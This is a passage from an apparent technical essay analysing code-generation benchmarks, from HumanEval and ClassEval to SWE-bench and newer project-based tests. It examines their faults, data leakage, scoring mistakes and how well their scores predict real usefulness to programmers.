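The tests for problem 73 have a worse fault. The description, as repeated in GPT-4o's program, asks for the minimum number of changes. For one four-by-four grid, the tests require the answer 8, but six changes are enough because one change can repair a row and a column at once. The 8 comes from adding the changes each row and each column would need separately, so a program that found the true minimum would fail.

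These four failures are drawn from a much larger number and may not be typical. However, the gains from including an example in the prompt support the same conclusion: o1-mini solved 14 more problems and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 17 more. An example can show what to call a function or what form its input takes, but it does not make the algorithm easier. So at least part of the drop on HumanEval Pro probably comes from details of the task's format.

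### Whole classes with shared data

A class offers a more natural test of connected code. Its functions, called *methods*, can call one another and change shared data stored in *fields*. For *ClassEval*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2023) spent about 500 person-hours writing 100 Python classes by hand, with 412 methods in total. The reference solutions average 45.7 lines, compared with 11.5 for HumanEval. About two thirds of the methods use a field and a quarter call another method of the same class.

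One task is to write a vending machine class. The prompt is a skeleton with a description of the class, the code that sets up its fields, and a signature and docstring for each method. `purchase_item` must reduce both the stock and the customer's balance, and `restock_item` must add to the same stock. One set of tests checks each method alone. For `purchase_item`, it fills the machine with ten Cokes at $1.25, sets the balance to 1.25, and checks that the method returns 0.0 and leaves nine Cokes. Another set calls the methods in sequence. It inserts a coin, buys a Coke, adds ten more, and checks that the display shows 19. A class passes only if it passes both sets.

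Du and colleagues had 11 models write the classes in three ways. In *holistic* generation, the model writes the whole class at once. In *incremental* generation, it writes one method at a time and sees the code of the earlier ones. In *compositional* generation, it also writes one method at a time but sees only the signatures of the others. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best when they wrote the whole class at once. The other models did better writing one method at a time, perhaps because they made poor use of long prompts.

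The table gives each model's pass@1 with its best strategy. The HumanEval scores come from an earlier paper.

| Model | HumanEval | ClassEval, single methods | ClassEval, whole classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| WizardCoder | 59.8% | 35.5% | 11.0% |
| Instruct-StarCoder | 34.1% | 23.4% | 10.0% |
| InCoder | 15.9% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| SantaCoder | 14.6% | 27.3% | 10.0% |

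Du and colleagues attribute the lower method scores to the difficulty of code that depends on other code. That explanation is consistent with the stronger models' results, but SantaCoder and InCoder wrote correct methods for ClassEval more often than correct functions for HumanEval.

On ClassEval, GPT-4 got 62.5% of methods right but only 37% of whole classes. Most of this drop occurs because a class has about four methods and counts as correct only if all of them work. If GPT-4 got each method right 62.5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 14% of its classes would be fully correct. The actual figure is higher because failures tend to cluster in the harder classes. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much trouble GPT-4 has connecting methods. The clustering doesn't prove that it connects them well either, because one misused field can break several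 methods at once.

Du and colleagues also compared methods by how many other methods their reference solutions call. Every model did best on methods that call none. Averaged over the models, 27.7% of the methods that call one other method were correct, and 27.6% of those that call two. If each call added a chance of failure, the second figure should be lower. Methods that call others may fail more often simply because their tasks are more complicated.

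The crashes are the clearest evidence of connection failures. Just over half of the errors that Du and colleagues logged were attribute errors, which Python raises when code tries to use a field or method that an object does not have. In one of their published examples, a class stores healthy weight ranges as a list of two dictionaries, the first for men and the second for women. GPT-3.5's method always read the first one, so it crashed for every woman. HumanEval's problems rarely allow this kind of mistake.

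### Classes in 2026

More recent models have narrowed but not closed the gap between classes and functions. The newest models in the studies below date from late 2025, so the results do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

In *CodeEval*, Brahman and Mahoor (2026) compared functions and classes most directly. They wrote 374 function problems and 228 class problems and tested 15 models on them.

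| Model | Functions | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| o4-mini | 91.6% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.3% | 65.2% |

Thirteen of the 15 models did worse on classes, by 2.4 to 14.1 points. For GPT-4.1 the difference is within the margin of error. CodeEval gives partial credit for each test passed, so these percentages are not pass rates, and a problem has only 2.4 tests on average. The classes are small. One stores a list without duplicates and needs a single field and a few short methods. The class problems may also be harder for reasons unrelated to connections between pieces of code, since they cover topics such as inheritance that a plain function does not need.

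The two exceptions are Command R+, which scored 3.3% on functions and 50.2% on classes, and Command R, which also did better on classes. A model that can write half the classes should be able to write more than 3.3% of the functions, so the grader probably rejected Command R+'s function answers because of their format.

Some early failures on ClassEval came from errors in the benchmark. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, found incomplete docstrings, signatures that did not match the solutions, and tests that depended on files, random numbers or the time. The example printed by Du and colleagues has a similar error. The vending machine's set-up code makes the balance an empty dictionary, while the docstrings treat it as a number. Liang and colleagues repaired all 100 tasks and ran eight models on both versions. Gemini 3 Flash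 solved 25% of the original tasks and 57% of the repaired ones when it wrote each class at once. The same model had the best direct result on the repaired set, 59%, when it wrote method by method. On the original set, no model exceeded 47%, ten points above GPT-4's result in 2023.

Liang and colleagues then showed the models a few tests for each method and allowed up to three repairs when one failed. Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120B both got 71% of classes right, with more than 90% of methods correct. Liang and colleagues call this difference a "composition gap", but almost all of it arises because a class is correct only if all its methods are. Gemini 3 Flash got about 91.5% of the methods right, and if the errors were independent, about 69% of classes with four methods would be correct.

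Liang and colleagues also compared the 55 classes in which some method depends on another with the 45 in which none does. All eight models did worse on the classes with dependencies, by 7.5 to 16.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash failed 20 of the 55 classes with dependencies and nine of the 45 without. Had it failed both kinds at the lower rate, it would have failed 11 of the 55, so dependencies could account for at most nine of its 29 failures. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120B gives about five of 29. Classes with dependencies may also be larger or harder in other ways, which would lower these numbers further. Liang and colleagues' description of dependencies as a primary driver of class failures is therefore too strong.

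Larger classes are still difficult. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built the 300 tasks in *ClassEval-Pro* by combining classes from GitHub projects created since January 2025. One task combines a database query builder with a game player's inventory. The average solution has 113 lines and about nine methods. When writing each class in one go, Qwen3-480B, the best of five models, solved 45.6% of the tasks, although 84.2% of its methods were correct. Chen, Xie and colleagues take this gap as evidence that models fail to coordinate methods. But if each of nine methods had an independent 84.2% chance of being correct, only about a fifth of the classes would be fully correct, so the gap alone does not show a coordination failure.

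GPT-5.1 solved 27.9% of the tasks when it wrote all the methods in one go, behind the much smaller Qwen3-30B at 40.5%. GPT-5.1's score rose to 37.3% when it wrote the methods in order of dependency, starting with those that rely on no others, so the 27.9% partly reflects the procedure.

Withholding information about the other parts can lower scores far more than any of this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each piece of a class separately, its score fell from 44.7% to 1.3%. In one class built this way, the set-up code stored a value as `_session_id`, but a method used `session_id`. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 11 points under a similar procedure on the repaired ClassEval, where the prompt includes the finished set-up code and so the field names. A model or a person who has to guess a name defined elsewhere in the program is likely to get it wrong.

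Three annotators also read 500 failed ClassEval-Pro classes in which at least one method worked, and assigned each failure to its most direct cause. They classed 56.2% as logic errors, such as a missing branch for offline users, which a model can also make in a single function. Another 38.0% were dependency errors, in which a class misuses its fields, its methods' interfaces or a library. In one, the model added a required argument to a method that should have read the value from a field, and every caller broke. Integration errors, where methods that look right separately do not work together, made up 2.6%. By this count, dependency and integration errors together cause about two fifths of the failures in classes that partly work.

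## Tests built from code in real projects

The vending machine and the other classes in these tests are not part of a larger project, and every function in HumanEval is standalone. Most functions that programmers write belong to a project and use code that is already there. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CoderEval*, analysed the 100 most popular Python projects and the 100 most popular Java projects on GitHub and found that over 70% of the functions were non-standalone. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) counted functions across 500 projects for their benchmark DevEval and found that 73.8% were non-standalone.

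Every function counts equally in these shares, so a one-line method that returns a stored name weighs as much as a long one. CoderEval's count also includes functions whose only outside dependency is a public library, and a model may know a popular library well from its training data. So although HumanEval omits the kind of function most common in real projects, a model with a perfect HumanEval score wouldn't necessarily fail 70% of a programmer's functions.

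### Functions taken out of their projects

A function can depend on code in its own class, elsewhere in its file, or in other files. Suppose an online shop has a `Cart` class with this method:

```python
def total(self, currency):
    net = sum(item.price for item in self.items)
    return convert(net * (1 + TAX_RATE), currency)
```

Here `self.items` is a field of the same class, `TAX_RATE` is a constant defined near the top of the same file, and `convert` comes from another file that handles currencies. A model that sees only the signature and a docstring can work out the arithmetic, but it can't open the files, as a programmer would, to find out what the project calls its tax rate, whether the rate is stored as 0.2 or 20, or the order of `convert`'s arguments.

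CoderEval has 230 such problems from 43 Python projects and 230 from 10 Java projects, including some standalone functions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues kept functions that experienced engineers considered common in real work. They dropped any with ten or more references to outside code, which they expected to be too hard for every model. A program grades each answer by putting it in place of the original function in the project and running the tests that execute it. The table gives pass@1 for the three models they tested. CodeGen and PanGu-Coder are small, with 300 to 350 million parameters, and ChatGPT is GPT-3.5.

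| Model | Python, standalone | Python, non-standalone | Java, standalone | Java, non-standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 18.1% | 6.2% | 26.3% | 7.3% |
| PanGu-Coder | 19.5% | 8.9% | 43.9% | 15.6% |
| ChatGPT | 35.9% | 15.5% | 64.9% | 19.7% |

Every model did at least twice as well on standalone functions as on functions that depended on other code in the project. But the prompt contained only the docstring, name and signature, with none of the project's code, so for a method like `total` the models had to guess names they had never seen. The gap comes mostly from this missing information, and a person given the same prompt would have failed many of the same problems.

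ChatGPT's Python scores don't follow the dependencies closely either. It solved 15.4% of the functions that need only the standard library, no better than its non-standalone score. It solved 21.0% of those that depend on other code in their file but only 8.7% of those that depend on their class. Each group has a few dozen functions, so these figures are rough.

CoderEval was much harder than HumanEval for ChatGPT, but not for CodeGen. With ten attempts, ChatGPT solved 30.0% of the Python problems in CoderEval and 73.0% of HumanEval, while CodeGen solved 23.5% and 22.8%. Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out that HumanEval's problems are more algorithmic than the standalone functions in real projects, which tend to do practical jobs such as converting a number to a string.

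Later benchmarks gave models the surrounding code. RepoCod (2024) takes 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects, and more than half of them depend on code elsewhere in the file or project. It grades answers with the tests the projects' developers wrote. All ten models in the original study solved fewer than 30% of the problems on the first attempt.

A test can reveal how a function behaves if it takes the easy approach of blanking out that function in the current version of a project and asking the model to restore it, because some of the remaining code is newer than the function and may call it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built HumanEvo to measure this effect. For each of its 400 Python and Java functions, they rolled the project back to its state just before a developer added the function. Using the current version instead inflated models' scores by 10.0% to 61.1%, depending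 on how the models obtained their context.

### From one function to a whole repository

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PolyCodeEval*, used the same 58 open-source projects for tasks of very different sizes, which earlier benchmarks had drawn from different places. The projects are in Python, Java, Go, C++ and JavaScript. There are four levels:

- In 2,324 tasks, the model writes one function, given its signature and a description.
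- In 150 tasks, it writes all the functions of one file, given the file's skeleton and a description of what each function does.
- In 58 tasks, it writes a whole repository, given a skeleton with the directories, files and public interfaces.
- In another 58, it writes the same repository from a written specification and an empty folder.

Yang and colleagues report three scores. *Build* is the share of answers that compile, *Test* is the average share of tests passed by the answers that compile, and *Full* is the share of all answers that compile and pass every test. Only Full corresponds to HumanEval's pass@1. The table shows one model's scores, those of GPT-5.4, at all four levels. RepoCoder is a 2023 method that searches the project for related code, drafts an answer and uses the draft to search again. Codex here means OpenAI's coding agent, in which a model reads files, runs commands and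 edits code in a loop, and not the 2021 model of the same name.

| Task | Average length | Set-up for GPT-5.4 | Build | Test | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 29 lines | Model alone | 63.5% | 91.0% | 48.8% |
| One function | 29 lines | With RepoCoder | 85.4% | 92.5% | 71.7% |
| One file | 898 lines | Model alone | 70.7% | 97.4% | 55.3% |
| One file | 898 lines | In Codex | 88.0% | 97.1% | 76.7% |
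| Repository with skeleton | 2,464 lines | In Codex | 60.3% | 89.3% | 29.3% |
| Repository from specification | 2,464 lines | In Codex | 63.8% | 88.5% | 20.7% |

Even GPT-5.4, released in 2026, got fewer than half of the single functions right without the project's code. Searching the project with RepoCoder added 23 points, which is the strongest evidence here that many failures on real functions come from missing information. RepoCoder used ten times as many tokens as the model alone and cost $370 instead of $46.

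Larger tasks were not always harder. The model alone scored higher on whole files than on single functions about a thirtieth of their length. Since the two sets only partly overlap, Yang and colleagues also compared 1,891 functions that occur in both. GPT-5.4 got 50.1% of them right when it wrote each one separately and 55.0% when the function came from a complete file it had written. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 40.2% and 51.6%. The file task gives the model more of the information it needs, because it includes the names, inputs and purposes of neighbouring functions.

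Those 1,891 functions come from 150 files, or about 13 per file. GPT-5.4's failures were concentrated in particular files. 55.3% of its files were fully correct, but almost none would have been if each function had failed independently 45% of the time. 29.3% of its files did not build.

Scores fall sharply from a file to a repository, partly because more code has more chances to contain an error. A repository is on average 2.7 times as long as one of the files, and 2.7 independent files at Codex's 76.7% would all be correct about 48% of the time. The measured score was 20.7%, less than half of that. Building a repository also involves choosing its structure, declaring its dependencies and configuring the build, and the agent has no existing correct code to rely on. Of the 58 repositories that Codex wrote from a specification, 21 did not build, 25 built but failed at least one test, and 12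 passed everything. With a skeleton, 17 passed everything, but the increase is too small to put much weight on.

Scores depend on the agent as well as the model. Codex raised GPT-5.4's score on files by 21 points, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which was 56.7% with the agent and 57.3% without it. In 20 of the 150 tasks, Claude Code crashed or ran past the ten-minute limit without producing anything that could be graded.

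PolyCodeEval's scores may also be somewhat too high. It removes a function from a finished project but leaves newer code in place, which HumanEvo found inflates scores. Methods that search the project could benefit most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the task descriptions from the original code and added tests where a project's own tests ran too little of it. Three models, including Sonnet, scored the descriptions, and three authors revised those that scored poorly. Tests written from existing code can still require behaviour that the description never mentions, which was a major flaw in SWE-bench.

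### A bug report, a codebase and a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or request posted on a project's GitHub page) and the change the project's developers made to resolve it. The original set has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. A model receives the issue text and the whole codebase as it was before the fix, and returns a patch, which is a list of edits to the files.

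The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests from the project. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed correctly. The other passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The model is not shown either set, and it solves the task only if every test passes.

A SWE-bench task doesn't specify which function to write or even which file to open, and the issue may describe only a symptom. The model therefore has to interpret a loose request and write code that fits with other code, two abilities that HumanEval hardly tests. It also has to find where to make the change.

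Issues are written for people who know the project, and many leave out details that the tests require. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task, and published the 500 that the engineers judged sound as SWE-bench Verified. It became the standard measure in announcements of new models. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) compiled developers' self-reported scores in June 2026 and listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%.

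### Faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had by then abandoned the benchmark, for reasons it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). Its engineers had examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

The largest group, 35.5% of the 138, had tests that only one implementation can pass. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so the tests crash on a working solution that uses any other name. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three issues and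 the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI called these extremely difficult or impossible to solve, and a model that failed all of them would score at most about 84%. Claude Fable 5 failed only about 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Either many of the faulty tasks are easier than OpenAI thought, perhaps because a strong model can predict a project's naming conventions, or the model had information that the description doesn't contain.

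OpenAI found direct evidence for the second explanation in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models about every task. All three could reproduce parts of some descriptions or fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced the fix's new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

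Such recall doesn't show how many points leaked solutions add to a score. The questioner could see the correct fix and had 15 turns to prompt a model for details, far more help than a model gets during the test. OpenAI reports that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but does not estimate the effect on the overall score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks, 731 of them in its public part. The best score on that part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after publishing a similar audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed 200 as broken, while a review by five engineers per task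 confirmed 249.

Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct a pass rate. Overly strict tests and missing requirements cause good patches to fail. But the engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that check too little, which let incomplete fixes pass. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, also objects that OpenAI published its findings without identifying the faulty tasks, so nobody else can exclude those tasks and recompute the scores.

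Even a sound test suite checks less than a project's developers do. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to accept them. They would have rejected many that had passed the tests.

### Project tests in late 2026

FrontierCode, a newer test from the AI company Cognition, tries to repair these faults by grading whether a patch is good enough to merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the test combines hidden tests with a maintainer-written checklist covering correctness, style and the project's conventions. Its task descriptions are a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that on the later version 2.0,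 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, so the gap between their scores is not purely a difference between models.

Short descriptions matter because SWE-bench Pro had moved back towards explicit prompts like HumanEval's. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) prints a SWE-bench Pro prompt that runs to 6,008 characters and names about 39 pieces of code. The prompt is that long because the fixed tests depend on those names, and it leaves a model little to interpret. *Senior SWE-Bench* instead words its requests like ordinary messages and has an AI agent adapt the tests to each submitted solution. This removes the `get_annotation` problem, but the score then also depends on the agent's judgement.

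For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects. The median request has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The single-function problems in MHPP have descriptions of about the same length, but their solutions are about 15 lines long. Pigott's graders give partial credit, but a patch that a maintainer would refuse to merge fails outright. Before release, Pigott checked that the reference solution scores full marks and an unchanged project scores zero. Pigott also held back 76 of the tasks to limit leakage. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 46.5%.

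Private code offers stronger protection against leakage. The ten tasks in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) come from codebases that companies licensed to the firm, and neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which had beaten it by 17 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

Several things could explain the reversal. Ten tasks is a very small sample. Real-SWE ran Fable inside Claude Code, while Pigott used one common platform for all models. Pigott also chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, which could put the models used in the selection at a disadvantage. The totals alone don't show which of these factors explain the reversal, or whether one model is better at some kinds of project.

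### Why pass@k does not carry over

HumanEval's scoring method assumes that attempts are quick and independent. A model can write ten versions of `incr_list` in seconds, but a coding agent may spend many minutes reading files and running commands on one task, and its user will normally run it once. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k with a large *k* measures something an agent's user doesn't care about.

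They also describe a mistake in applying the formula. The mistake is to run an agent once and to count unit tests instead of complete answers, with the number of tests as *n* and the number passed as *c*. Suppose a patch passes 4 of 10 tests. Then "pass@5" comes out as

$$1 - \frac{\binom{6}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1 - \frac{6}{252} \approx 0.976$$

A patch that passes 2 of 5 tests gets a perfect score of 1, because only three tests failed, so any set of five must include a pass. Neither patch solves its task, so both should get 0. In a simulation, the mistaken scoring method gave 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct one gave 0.00 to 0.12.

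Jiang and colleagues present this as current practice but demonstrate it only in their own program. SWE-bench avoids the mistake by counting a task as solved only when every test passes. Jiang and colleagues' remedy, reliability@k, is Chen and colleagues' formula with complete runs as *n*. For *k* above 1, it still rewards a single success among several attempts. An agent that succeeds in one run out of five would have a reliability@5 of about 67%, so the name is misleading. The average success rate over several complete runs, which is pass@1, suits their argument better. ExpertCrowd-SWE runs each task five times, and Real-SWE runs each task eight times.

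The warning about counting tests does hold for real projects. Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Code on five SWE-bench Verified tasks from the astronomy library Astropy. It solved one, yet its patches passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests, because most tests in an established project check things that already work. For one task, the patch passed all 644 old tests but failed both tests that checked the fix. OpenAI had got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the fix for that same task. Jiang and colleagues don't name the model behind their agent, but the failure is a reminder that a solution in the training data doesn't guarantee a pass. The agent also could not run any tests, so its one success in five is weak evidence of its ability.

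### What a project task gains and loses

Tasks taken from real projects test what most of a programmer's functions require, and their scores can still distinguish leading models, which HumanEval's no longer can. They also include the kinds of requests people actually make. Adding more tests to HumanEval would not give it these qualities.

Tests built from code in real projects cost far more to run than HumanEval, which takes most small models less than an hour on one graphics processor. According to Franzen, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0 at its high effort setting and $44.70 at its maximum, where it scored lower than at the setting just below maximum. Benchmarks this expensive tend to have few tasks or few repeated runs, and so a wide margin of error.

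Leakage is at least as serious as it is for HumanEval, because the fix, the discussion and the release notes are all public. Tests are also harder to write. The signature of a function such as `incr_list` determines how a test calls it, but a patch can solve an issue in many ways. The original developers wrote their tests for the solution they chose, so those tests may reject other correct patches. EvalPlus repaired HumanEval without dropping any of its tasks, but within five months OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks built from real projects.

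The main drawback of these tests is that they make failures harder to diagnose. A model that fails a SWE-bench task may have misread the issue, opened the wrong file, misused a function from another module, written a faulty algorithm or chosen a name that the tests don't use, but the score records only the failure. A rise from 40% to 50% is good evidence that a model has become more useful in projects, but it gives little indication of which skill improved. PolyCodeEval's paired comparison, which tested models on the same function alone and inside its file, is a better guide to whether a model can use the code around it. Nobody has yet published a similar comparison of loose and explicit requests that uses the same project and tests.

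## Whether HumanEval scores predict results on other tests and in use

Project tests measure much of what HumanEval leaves out, but they cost far more to run. HumanEval could still be enough for someone who only needs to know which model is better, if the models that write the best short functions are also the best at interpreting loose requests and building large programs. In the same way, a vocabulary quiz can rank children by reading ability without having them read a passage.

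If the defence is right, models should rank in much the same order on other tests as on HumanEval, and programmers should get more done with higher-scoring models.

### How a rank correlation works

Researchers usually compare two orderings with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. They rank the *n* models on each test, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

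A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For example, *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and reports a correlation of 0.79 between the rankings of 30 agents before and after the change.

Here are five invented models with scores on HumanEval and on a test built from real projects.

| Model | HumanEval | Project test | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on project test | *d*² |
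|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 41% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 95% | 58% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 78% | 30% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 52% | 12% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 29% | 3% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. HumanEval scores identify the weak models here, but anyone who uses them to choose between A and B picks the wrong one. For A and B alone, the correlation is −1.

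Adding more weak models hides the problem further. If HumanEval orders the bottom 15 of 20 models perfectly and the top five backwards, the squared rank differences add up to 40 and ρ is still 0.97. Small samples are unreliable too. Five models can come in 120 different orders, and five of those orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so chance alone produces such a result about once in 24 tries.

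### Whether skills rise together

Broad comparisons of benchmarks support the defence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied a method from intelligence testing to 19 models' scores on HumanEval and on four tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The method finds the weighted average of the five scores that best captures the differences between models. This average captured 90% of the variance, and HumanEval had about as much weight in it as the other tests. A model's HumanEval score was therefore a good guide to its results on tests that involve no programming.

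Part of this arises because newer models are better at almost everything, so two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases even if they have little else in common. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, too few to show that the skills have become less closely related.

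Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used newer and more plentiful data, but it did not include HumanEval. The 96 entries are model configurations, so the same model can appear more than once at different effort settings. Across twelve benchmarks, including one of command-line work, the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and no pair had a negative correlation. But a single overall index lost some information. When Zhu predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, three factors did better than one under the linear methods that fitted best, while one did better than three under methods based on decision trees.

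### HumanEval against other coding tests

HumanEval predicts related coding skills well when models differ widely in strength. Du and colleagues tested six models, with HumanEval scores from 14.6% to 85.4%, on writing whole classes, and the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.90. *TestGenEval* (2024), a benchmark in which models write unit tests for real code, compares its scores with those on HumanEval, the knowledge test MMLU and TestEval, another test-writing benchmark. Its scores correlated most strongly with those on HumanEval. They correlated least with those on TestEval, in part because one model failed to follow TestEval's prompt.

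The agreement disappears among strong models. The HumanEval Pro results include seven models that score from 90.2% to 97.6% on HumanEval, four of them tied, and the correlation between their scores on the two tests is about −0.16. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) likewise concludes that the gaps between models on HumanEval have become too small to distinguish them.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), mostly at NVIDIA, tried to predict which base model would make a good coding agent after further training, which is expensive. Base models cannot be tested as agents directly, and five of the six they tried on SWE-bench Verified solved nothing. They therefore compared ten base models' scores on simpler tests, including HumanEval, with the agent scores of the finished models that developers had made from them.

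| Test given to the base model | Correlation with SWE-bench Verified | Correlation with Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.394 | −0.571 |
| MBPP | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| LiveCodeBench, contest problems | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| CRUXEval-O, predicting a program's output | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench, completing code with context from other files | 0.830 | 0.505 |

With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and a rough 95% interval around −0.394 runs from −0.8 to 0.3. The negative correlations therefore don't show that a high HumanEval score is a bad sign, but even a correlation of 0.3 would be far too weak to support the defence.

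Yu, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the simpler tests predict SWE-bench Verified scores poorly because their own scores are bunched together. MBPP scores ran only from 67.2% to 86.0%, while the finished models' SWE-bench Verified scores ran from 38.8% to 80.6%. Bunching probably isn't the full explanation, because RepoBench scores had an even narrower range, from 73.2% to 82.8%, and RepoBench was the best predictor. The tests' content is a more likely reason, since RepoBench gives the model code from other files, as a project does. The developers' different training methods also add noise to every row of the table.

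BigCodeBench keeps HumanEval's function-writing format but is designed to be more realistic. Its instructions are more complex, its typical prompt is nearly three times as long, and its solutions have to call outside libraries. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues list it as a related benchmark but did not measure how well it predicts agent scores.

### General ability or practice for the test

Even a high correlation would not explain why two scores rise together. The model may have become better at programming, or its developer may have trained it on exercises resembling each popular benchmark. Krakauer notes that laboratories optimise against known benchmarks, so the second explanation is a real possibility. The difference matters to anyone who defends HumanEval by citing the correlation, because training aimed at HumanEval would not improve a skill that no popular benchmark covers.

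*SwiftEval* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for the Swift programming language, reports that model size had a correlation of 0.30 with HumanEval scores and 0.50 with SwiftEval scores. The benchmark's developers take the lower figure as evidence that models have memorised HumanEval. This evidence is weak, because a ceiling on HumanEval scores would also lower the correlation, and size is a crude measure of ability now that some small models beat larger, older ones.

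Comparing a model's scores on both tests before and after a change in its training is more informative. Instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score much less on HumanEval Pro than on HumanEval. This suggests that tuning may have given the model practice with HumanEval's format, but doubts about its score before tuning weaken the evidence.

### Programmers working with stronger and weaker models

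Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested whether HumanEval scores predict how useful a model is. They had 243 people, 80% of them computer science students, solve short Python tasks for 35 minutes. Some had no AI help, and the others had either autocomplete suggestions or a chat window, powered by one of seven models. The 17 tasks included problems from HumanEval, data manipulation, and additions to existing code.

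People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The average was 78 seconds shorter with GPT-3.5, 64 seconds shorter with CodeLlama-34B and 60 seconds shorter with GPT-4o. It was 10 seconds longer with CodeLlama-7B, the weakest on HumanEval. Only the difference for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. No model significantly raised the number of tasks people finished.

The weakest model was also the least useful, as HumanEval would predict, but the relationship weakened among stronger models. In the chat version, CodeLlama-34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7B, and people using it were 22.8% faster than those using the smaller model. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. GPT-4o gave no significant further gain. Mozannar and colleagues infer that benchmark gains may stop mattering in practice beyond a certain point.

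That may be right, but the study is too small to establish it. Each condition had roughly 25 to 35 people, and the 95% interval around the 8.3% runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. GPT-4o came out later than the other models, so the researchers added its group afterwards instead of assigning people to it at random.

With AI help, people were 26.3% faster at data manipulation and 17.1% faster at changing existing code, but 11.4% slower at algorithmic problems, nearly all of which came from HumanEval. HumanEval gives the model a finished docstring, but in this study the assistants received the task description only if the programmer typed it in. Explaining a short function can take as long as writing it. The researchers had also deliberately included some problems that GPT-3.5 fails.

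### Which suggestions developers accept

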